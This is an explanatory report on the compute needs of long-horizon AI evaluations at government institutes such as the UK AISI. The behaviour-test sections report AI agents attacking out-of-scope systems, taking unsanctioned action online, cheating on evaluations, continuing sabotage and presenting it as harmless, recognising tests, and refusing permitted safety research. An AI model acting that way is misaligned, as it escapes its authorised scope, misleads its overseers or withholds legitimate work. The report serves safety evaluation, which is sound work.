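# Long-horizon AI safety research and the compute it requires in government institutes

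## Long tasks, AI agents and the institutes that test them

Long-horizon AI safety research is the study of what AI systems can do, and how they behave, on tasks that would take a skilled person hours, days or weeks. Companies, universities and charities do some of this work, and government bodies do a growing share. One of these bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examined more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems in its first two years of testing, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

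Testing AI models on long tasks is expensive because a model can compute for hours, compared with the few seconds it may take to answer a question, and somebody has to pay for that computation or own the machines. The amount of computation a public institute needs depends on what the model does during the task.

### An agent at work

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. Tokens are also the unit of price. Customers pay for both the text they send to a model and the text it returns, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again. Researchers call the program that connects the model to its tools a scaffold.

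METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how long a task AI models can complete. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of its test tasks, which is to write functions that process payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any payment twice. The specification is 3,000 words long. Human experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to METR's data.

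An agent might begin by reading the roughly 4,000-token specification and issuing a command to list the available files. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the record. The model then reads the specification, its command and the output, and writes a first version of the function that matches two payments. It runs a test, which fails because a payment made just after midnight in Tokyo falls on the previous day in London. The scaffold adds the error message to the record, and the model reads the record again, corrects the function and reruns the test. The agent may take hundreds more steps like these before it submits its work.

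A run is one complete attempt by one agent at one task. The same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so METR launches six independent runs for each task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The record grows during a run and can exceed the model's context window, the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can take in at once. The scaffold then has to drop part of the record or replace it with a summary.

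The context window is a property of the model, but the tester sets the token budget, which is the most tokens an agent may use on one attempt before the test stops it. An agent that reaches its budget with the payment functions half written fails the attempt, even if another million tokens would have been enough. Researchers call the computation a model uses while working on a task test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used to train it. Testers usually limit test-time compute by setting a token budget.

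### Why length makes a task hard

In a multiple-choice test, the model answers each question in a single reply, and getting one wrong doesn't make the next any harder. In the payment task, however, a wrong assumption about time zones in the first hour can affect every function the agent writes afterwards, and the agent may discover the mistake late or never.

If a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing the task is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance rises to about 90%. An improvement that would barely show up in a short test can therefore make a long task feasible. This calculation underestimates agents that notice and fix their errors, an ability that seems to matter a good deal. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR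 paper that introduced the measure discussed below, attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

In AISI's biology tests, models outscored experts on questions but had trouble completing a design task. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, and in 2024 models overtook the score of biologists with doctorates on them. AISI also asked agents to design plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The agents could find the required sequences in online databases, but AISI found that models still struggled to carry a design through from start to finish, for example because they failed to join the sequences in the correct order. The question set alone would not have revealed this weakness. The models in that comparison date from October 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well have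 overcome it.

A task is long in this sense only if its steps depend on each other. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Debugging a complicated system counts as a long task, because each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

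### The time horizon

The most widely used measure of progress on such work is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR obtains it in stages. It first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average, and times them on its tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. METR then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

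P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β fixes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task of length h gives a probability of one half. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × 0.25^(1/β). If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of three hours. Anyone who quotes a time horizon therefore has to say which success rate it refers to.

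A time horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often misread it as the time for which an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks and is not 50% on each one. METR examined how an agent based on GPT-5, whose horizon it then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, performed on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

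METR's 50% time horizon has risen from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), three hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), according to Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a revised and larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

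AISI publishes its own series for cybersecurity, where an agent has to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It reports the 80% horizon and limits each run to 2.5 million tokens, so its figures look much smaller than METR's. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. That figure isn't directly comparable with METR's hours, because the tasks, success rate and token budget all differ. The growth rates are easier to compare. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% figures for about the same period. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later scored well above AISI's trend.

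### Where the measurement gives out

The recent measurements are the least certain. METR warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lower estimates can be uncertain too, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee reports that David Rein of METR has insisted the group is serious when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy". To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it has few that the best models fail.

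AISI has the same problem. Its longest cyber task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six of its tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. It has two harder exercises, including a simulated attack on a corporate network, "The Last Ones", but two are too few to fit a curve.

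In November 2026, METR published an update on AI abilities relevant to AI research, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to MIT Technology Review, as cited in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities continue to improve exponentially. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

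Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means the older part of the trend deserves less weight than a straight line on METR's chart suggests.

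Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score all of them and that, by METR's own account, few of them punish mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than those on benchmarks. OpenAI's internal figures partly support this. Its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and on 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A benchmark horizon of 12 hours would suggest much higher rates. However, these rates do not come from a fixed test, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. METR also times people who are new to a task,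 and they are slower than insiders would be.

Which of these objections matters depends on how the time horizon is used. METR's chart is weak evidence for a forecast of office automation. Time horizons measured on tidy tasks are more informative for a security institute, because a machine can check the result of much of what worries it, such as breaking into a computer system. But a real network may have defenders who react to a clumsy intruder, and AISI states that its results do not show how models would perform against defended systems.

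### What the institutes do

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests models for abilities relevant to cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and escape from human control. It also tests how easily users can get round developers' safeguards. Its website tells prospective recruits that it has more than 100 technical staff, "substantial funding and computing resources" and priority access to leading models. AISI shares its results with other parts of government, including the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses. The US counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was reportedly renamed in late 2026. Several other countries have similar bodies. METR is not a government body, but it runs its tests on Inspect, a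 free software framework that AISI built. It relies on philanthropy and, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, on free computing credits from the companies whose models it tests.

Most government institutes cannot compel a developer to give them a model. The main exception is the European Union, whose AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation. Institutes without this power rely on voluntary agreements, and their findings depend on what the developer provides. After AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the model, which became the first to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Institutes can test open-weight models without a developer's permission because anyone can download their parameters, but AISI found that two leading ones performed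 on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Two meanings of "long-horizon"

Officials and research funders also use "long-horizon research" for work whose benefits lie many years off, whether or not it involves long tasks. AISI's cyber measurements involve tasks of up to 12 hours, but they are useful now because they inform how the government prepares for risks that AISI expects UK organisations to face within months. In the same month, AISI announced a report on how today's means of overseeing AI systems might degrade as models advance. Its benefits may be years away, but a study of that kind does not need an agent to spend even a day on a task. The two senses are easy to confuse in a funding application, and the mistake is costly because a long task can use many millions of tokens, while a long wait for benefits does not add to a project's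 token use.

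## What long-horizon safety research consists of

AISI's *Our Research Agenda* divides most of the institute's work by type of risk, such as cyber misuse, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. For planning a compute budget, it is more useful to sort studies by what the researchers want to find out, because two studies of the same risk can need different kinds of compute from different suppliers. Capability tests check whether an agent can finish a long task, and behaviour tests check whether it stays within its instructions while it works. Elicitation studies measure how much better a model does with good tools and instructions. Other studies involve training models or examining their internal workings, which requires access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts.

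### Capability tests

AISI found that in late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of its software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. The institute has since built far harder tests.

One of these is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research on a network with separate corporate, management and research sections. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that monitors individual computers for attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier exercises, Zero Energy has no planted attack route. The agent starts on a machine with no login credentials, and AISI tells it only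 to gain administrative control of the research section, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an infrastructure fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, but its fastest took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at its median price would cost about $2,000, which is probably much less than AISI spent on building the network.

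AISI describes the results as a minimum for what the models can do, and a better scaffold, a larger budget or human help might improve the results. However, a configuration error put the agents further inside the network than AISI intended, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and no human defenders were watching. The test is therefore good evidence that these models can take over a small hardened network once they have a foothold, but weak evidence about whether they could get in from outside or escape notice. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

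Success in Zero Energy is all or nothing, so the success rate can't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to finishing. AISI's earlier exercise, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and the institute counts how many an agent completes. According to The Decoder, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Counting steps reveals differences between models even when they fail, which is useful when each attempt is expensive.

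Some capability tests cover AI research itself, which AISI tracks because agents that do it well could greatly speed up AI development. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven models 36 such tasks. In each task, the agent had 2 to 12 hours to improve a program that worked but performed poorly. An automated checker scored the result from 0 to 1 against the starting program and an expert's solution. The main comparison took 756 runs, with three per model on each task.

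Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on average scores, but only 0.122 when Li and colleagues compared each model's best run out of three. The weaker models could often find a good solution, but they did so less consistently. Only 3 of the 252 best solutions qualified as new approaches. The whole evaluation, including further experiments on scaffolds and on learning from past attempts, cost about $100,000 in model time. A run cost $89.90 on average with Claude Opus 4.7, $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and $3.90 with LongCat-2.0, so the choice of models can affect the total cost more than the number of tasks does.

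### Behaviour tests

An agent that works alone for 15 hours can do things that nobody asked for, and a capability score won't show them. In September 2026 AISI published an evaluation of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave the model a security task in a full simulation and recorded whether it attacked simulated software outside the task's scope. The model completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The safeguards that normally block such activity were off.

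GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, but thinks the same behaviour is possible outside one. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

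OpenAI got the opposite ranking when it gave the two models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, although OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

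The two sets of results can both be right, because how often a model oversteps depends on the situation as well as the model. OpenAI's training may have worked in situations like those in its own test but not in AISI's. Since a developer's 0% may not hold elsewhere, a public institute has good reason to write its own scenarios and pay for the tokens to run them.

AISI has also examined how models behave when asked to do AI safety research. AI companies increasingly use models for this work, and a model that quietly did it badly could make later models less safe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in the role of a research assistant inside a leading AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

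They built each scenario by varying four things:

- the aim of the research, which might be to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself or just to improve its mathematics
- the activity, such as writing training data or summarising experiments
- whether the research would change the tested model itself or a different one
- whether the tested model worked alone or with a user.

A second model, the evaluator, played the user and made up the tools' output. If the tested model refused or mentioned a test, the evaluator could rewind the conversation and try another approach. A grader model then flagged possible sabotage, and the researchers read a sample of the flagged transcripts.

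Souly and colleagues confirmed no cases of sabotage, and every flagged transcript they read was a false alarm. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research that would reduce models' autonomy or contribute to their own training. Outside the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help format descriptions of the study's scenarios, because doing so would assist research on deception or harmful capabilities.

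The main doubt about the study is that the models may have behaved well because they suspected a test. The pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without step-by-step reasoning and 17.1% with it, against 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make the setting more realistic, Souly and colleagues imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. On everyday tasks, the best model could tell the imitation's transcripts from real ones only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios remained much easier to spot because the tasks themselves were unusual, which a more realistic setting can't change. But if an unusual task would make a model equally suspicious in real use, its behaviour in the test may still be a fair guide to what it would do there.

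*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, AISI's April 2026 follow-up, tested four newer Claude models in 297 scenarios. It again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, almost never refused. AISI also added a continuation test, in which the tested model takes over work that another model has already begun to sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 3%, and Claude Opus 4.7 never. When Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was openly reasoned about in the earlier record, it presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

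A continuation test puts a model in a situation it may never face in practice, so these rates don't predict how often it would sabotage real research. They are still relevant to long tasks, because one agent may well take over another's half-finished work. AISI also found that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. This weakens the reassuring result more than the worrying one, because a model that recognises a test has an obvious reason to behave well but not to behave badly.

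The compute for these tests depends on how many tokens the tested model, the evaluator and the grader use, including in branches of the conversation that the evaluator abandons. A budget that covers only the tested model will therefore be too small.

Researchers can also get evidence about behaviour by reading transcripts from capability evaluations they have already run, which takes staff time but no further use of the tested model. AISI staff manually review transcripts from all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating hasn't inflated the scores, and in July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

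### Elicitation studies

A model's test score also depends on the scaffold and the instructions, so a careless test can make the model look less capable than it is. AISI has a research programme on getting models to perform as well as current technology allows.

AISI used SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, to compare the strongest model in a simple scaffold with the strongest agent that outside developers had built. The difference was largest in late 2024, when the better scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, and AISI isn't sure why. Scaffolds may matter less to newer models, the benchmark may have become too easy, or developers may not yet have built good scaffolds for the latest models.

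The more recent results from Li and colleagues suggest that scaffolds now affect reliability more than peak performance. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code gave more consistent results in their own developers' scaffolds than in a shared one, but their best scores hardly changed. Experience from other tasks raised the average score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.093 but lowered that of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.017. For a security institute, peak performance may be the more important measure, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs to succeed only once, although low reliability makes that success more expensive.

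Elicitation uses tokens in the same way as a capability test but needs more runs, because researchers repeat the same tasks under each set of conditions. Comparing two scaffolds on all 36 of Li and colleagues' tasks, with three runs per task on each scaffold, would take 216 runs. At the average price for Claude Opus 4.7, that is about $19,400, not counting trial runs to improve the scaffolds. AISI also has cyber experts work alongside models to find out how little human help an agent needs to complete a task, which takes staff time as well as tokens.

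### Training models and examining their internals

Behaviour tests rely on what a model writes, which can be a serious limitation. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested in the study by Souly and colleagues, but they had no access to its reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that it did not recognise the tests. A researcher who has the weights can record the values a model computes internally and look for signs that it has recognised a test. She can also change the model and see what difference that makes.

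In October 2026 AISI published a study of open-weight protein models, which are AI models used in biological research. It assessed whether leaving hazardous material out of the training data makes these models safer. AISI found this filtering effective and selective, but its effect may not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on other data. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so testing whether a safeguard survives it requires a copy of the weights and processors to do the training.

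Much research of this kind, including that study, doesn't involve an agent working on a long task. It becomes long-horizon when, for example, researchers fine-tune a model and then observe how it behaves over hours of work. They need compute to run the model as well as to train it.

### Tokens or GPU-hours

When an institute tests a closed model, the model stays on machines that the developer controls or approves, and the institute pays to use it through an interface. Whether the study concerns capability, behaviour or elicitation, the compute it needs is counted in tokens. Research that trains a model or examines its internals needs GPU-hours, on processors that the institute owns, rents or borrows. Tokens and GPU-hours are not interchangeable. An institute with a large allocation on a public supercomputer can't run GPT-6 Astra there, because OpenAI keeps the weights, and credits from OpenAI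 don't cover fine-tuning an open-weight model on the institute's own machines.

The same question can require either kind of compute, depending on who studies it. OpenAI used more than 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests. That is about what 1,000 A100s could do in 29 days. OpenAI could count the work in GPU-hours because it ran its own models. An outside institute running a similar search through the paid interface would pay by the token.

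Using an open-weight model does not always require GPU-hours either. Li and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro through a provider's interface, and a run cost $4.30 on average at public token prices. An institute that only wants to see what such a model can do may find this cheaper than running its own processors, but it would have to send its test material to an outside company.

A behaviour study on a fine-tuned open-weight model is harder to classify. Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on eight processors for 24 hours, which takes 192 GPU-hours. They then run it through 300 two-hour scenarios, 20 at a time, on the same processors. That makes 15 batches and takes another 240 GPU-hours, so observing the model takes more compute than fine-tuning it. The project also needs tokens if the evaluator and grader are closed models, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Souly and colleagues used as their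 evaluator. The researchers would call this a behaviour test, but if they asked only for model credits, they couldn't run the model they wanted to study.

A study that uses only closed models may still need GPU-hours. Four of Li and colleagues' tasks ask the agent to write faster code for GPUs, and the agent needs a GPU to test its code. The institute would buy tokens for the agent and supply GPU-hours for its experiments. A grant application should therefore list every model in the study, where each will run, whether anyone will alter or inspect its weights, and what hardware the tasks require.

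Some research on closed models requires the developer's permission, however much an institute can spend on tokens or GPU-hours. Souly and colleagues could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models because they had been given access to it, but they had no such access for GPT-5. An institute that wants to examine a closed model's internals needs an agreement that grants even more access.

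## Why longer tasks take more computation

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold has to send it the whole record of the work at every step. The model therefore processes much more text at its hundredth step than at its first, even if it only lists some files at that step.

### The growing record

Suppose that each step adds d tokens to the record. The model receives d tokens at the first step, 2d at the second and Nd at step N. Over N steps it processes

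d × (1 + 2 + ... + N) = d × N(N + 1)/2

tokens. If d is 1,000, a run of 100 steps processes about 5 million tokens and a run of 1,000 steps about 500 million. Ten times as many steps take a hundred times as many tokens. The record of the longer run is only 1 million tokens long when the agent finishes, but the model has read the average token in it about 500 times.

Real runs are less regular. One step may add a one-line error message and the next a whole file, and the scaffold also sends a fixed set of instructions every time. Input still accounted for most of the cost in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight models four times each on 500 software repairs from SWE-bench, with a scaffold that carried the whole record forward unchanged. On average, an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single question about code,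 and about 1,200 times as many as one in a chat about code. In *AIM* (2026), a study of agents that do automated research, runs on one task averaged 370 million input tokens and only 1 million output tokens.

Some of that input is wasted. Bai and colleagues found that in the most expensive runs on a given problem, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Accuracy rose a little between the cheapest run and the next cheapest, then levelled off. Opening a file unnecessarily can add many tokens because the model rereads the contents at every later step. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file at step 10 of a 200-step run, rereading it adds 950,000 tokens by the end.

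### Compaction

By its last step, the 1,000-step run needs a context window of a million tokens, which is more than many models have. Scaffolds usually handle this by compaction, which replaces the record with a summary. If the scaffold restarts from a short summary every 200 steps, each stretch processes about 20 million tokens, and the whole run processes about 100 million instead of 500 million. A 2,000-token summary, sent at each of the 800 steps after the first restart, adds only 1.6 million.

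With a restart every m steps, the total is roughly d × N(m + 1)/2, so it grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gave agents 100 million tokens per task, relies on the same reasoning. Because the context window limits how much a model can read at one step, the total on a very long run becomes proportional to the amount of new text.

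AISI's researchers use compaction in their tests. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) set the scaffold to summarise the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. At 1,000 tokens a step, the scaffold summarises every 130 steps, and a 1,000-step run processes about 64 million tokens. The study's largest budget, 100 million tokens for the simulated network attack The Last Ones, would allow about 1,500 such steps.

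A summary can omit something the agent needs later. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes a related method, in which the scaffold removes selected parts of the record and keeps the rest. When the record was limited to about 50,000 tokens, costs fell to as little as a third of those with limits above 120,000, and accuracy did not measurably suffer. But tasks took up to twice as long, because agents went back to code they had already examined. Limits between 80,000 and 120,000 tokens gave the best balance on these coding tasks, though the best range may well differ for other work. In a behaviour test, a summary could also drop the instruction that the researchers want to see the agent follow.

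Keeping an agent's full conversation history can also waste tokens. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes agents that were meant to keep improving a GPU program but repeatedly declared their work optimal and waited, even after prompts to continue and restarts. Each restarted agent resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop, so it mostly used the extra tokens to reach the same decision again. A large token count on a long task is therefore weak evidence that the agent did a lot of work.

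### Caching and the bill

Providers avoid repeating most of the computation at each step. When a model processes a token, it computes internal values that it uses to process later tokens. These values depend only on that token and the text before it. If a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the provider can therefore reuse the stored values and compute only the new part, a technique called prefix caching. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that prefix caching affects both the speed and the cost of running agents, because their later requests repeat much of the earlier conversation.

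*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports one run of 153 requests in which the record grew to 164,000 tokens. The software counted the whole record at each request, but the machine had to compute a median of 2,900 tokens, less than 2% of the record at its longest.

Repeated input costs providers much less than new input, so they can charge less for it. It still costs something because the stored values take up scarce memory and the model has to consult them for each new token. Suppose new input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input costs 50 cents. The 100-step run above sends the model 5.05 million tokens, 100,000 of them new and 4.95 million repeated. The input would cost about $25 without caching and about $3 with it, and repeated text would still account for five-sixths of the $3. Bai and colleagues likewise found that input drives the cost of coding agents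 even with caching.

Caching works only while the beginning of the record stays the same. If the scaffold deletes an old file listing from the middle, the provider has to recompute the stored values for everything after it. The larger records in *Beyond Compaction* cost so much more because each deletion left more text to process again. Storage is also limited, so a provider may discard the values while an agent waits an hour for a program to finish.

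An institute therefore cannot work out the cost of a run from its token count alone. It also needs to know how many tokens were new input, cached input and output, and the price of each. According to *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Claude Opus 4.6's best run on The Last Ones used 100 million tokens and cost about $80, or 80 cents per million. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, by contrast, cost about $2.30 per million.

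Researchers also count tokens in different ways. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), agents forecast news events over a simulated three months. One run by GPT-5.5 took 3,700 turns, filled the model's context window several times and used 12.4 million tokens, or about 3,350 per turn. Goel and colleagues describe their totals as unique tokens, so this figure doesn't count the earlier record again at every turn. If that record averaged 100,000 tokens, including the repeats would bring the total to about 370 million. McFadyen and colleagues count all input, output and reasoning tokens, while *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* sets its budgets in output tokens alone. Two token budgets are directly comparable only if they count the same kinds of tokens.

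### Tokens and human time

The derivation relates tokens to the number of steps, but an institute usually knows only how long a task takes a person. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, plots the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each task against the time the task takes a skilled human. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, with 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, with 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

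Longer tasks needed more tokens even in the successful run that used the fewest. AISI concludes that the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, and that inefficient agents only partly explain high token use. It says an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI describes the relationship as a power law, in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of the other, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0.

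If the exponent applies to human time, it is inconsistent with the examples. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so an exponent of 0.7 gives an increase of about 18-fold, and an exponent of 1.0 gives 60-fold. Going from thousands of tokens to millions is normally an increase of about 1,000-fold, and even going from just under 10,000 to 1 million is about 100-fold.

The examples make more sense if the exponent describes how the time horizon grows with tokens. If the horizon grows as tokens to the power of 0.7, then tokens grow as the horizon to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. An hour-long task would then need about 350 times as many tokens as a minute-long one. The table is based on an assumed 2 million tokens for an hour's work, and counts a week as 40 working hours.

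| How tokens grow | One minute | One hour | One week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human time to the power of 0.7 | 114,000 | 2 million | 26 million |
| Human time to the power of 1.0 | 33,000 | 2 million | 80 million |
| Human time to the power of 1.43 | 5,800 | 2 million | 390 million |
| AISI's description | thousands | millions | billions |

The exponent of 1.43 comes closest to AISI's description, although its estimate for a week still falls short of billions. At the other end of AISI's range, the exponent is 1.0, so the relationship is proportional whichever direction is chosen.

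Other figures from AISI support the second interpretation. When AISI raised the budget on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% time horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. A sevenfold increase in the horizon from 20 times as many tokens implies an exponent of about 0.65. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, which implies 0.6. However, these figures measure the length of task that a model completes reliably, while AISI's power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task.

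AISI, by contrast, states that the compute an agent needs "scales in proportion to" human time, which suggests an exponent near 1. The Last Ones is also consistent with this, though a single exercise is weak evidence. AISI estimates that it takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, appears to be the technical paper that would settle which relationship the exponent describes. Its abstract covers how success rates change with the token budget but gives no exponent for human time. AISI lists the power law itself as forthcoming work, so the question remains open. The table's estimates for a week-long task differ by a factor of 15 depending on the answer.

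A single exponent may also be too simple. If an agent's steps increase in proportion to human time, the growing record should make tokens rise with the square of human time on short tasks, but only in proportion to it once compaction begins. This pattern could produce the jump from thousands of tokens for a minute-long task to millions for an hour-long one, but it would make billions for a week-long task harder to explain. The claim about a week is probably an extrapolation, at least for cyber work, because even The Last Ones, a harder exercise than the 78 cyber tasks in the comparison, takes an expert only about half a working week.

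Using only the successful run that took the least computation on each task introduces errors of its own. Agents solve short tasks often, so the lowest figure for a short task comes from many successes and is likely to be close to the true minimum. When only one or two runs solved a long task, the true minimum may be much lower than the observed one, which would make the fitted line too steep. But tasks that no agent solved are missing from the data, and they probably include some of the most demanding long ones, so their omission would make the line too flat. It is hard to say which error is larger.

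For individual tasks, the time a person would need is a poor guide to token use. SWE-bench includes estimates of how long each repair would take a professional. When Bai and colleagues compared these with the tokens their agents used, the rank correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. The correlation may be low partly because nearly all the repairs take less than four hours and the times are estimates. AISI's tasks cover a wider range, so a general trend is easier to see, but AISI also reports significant variation around it.

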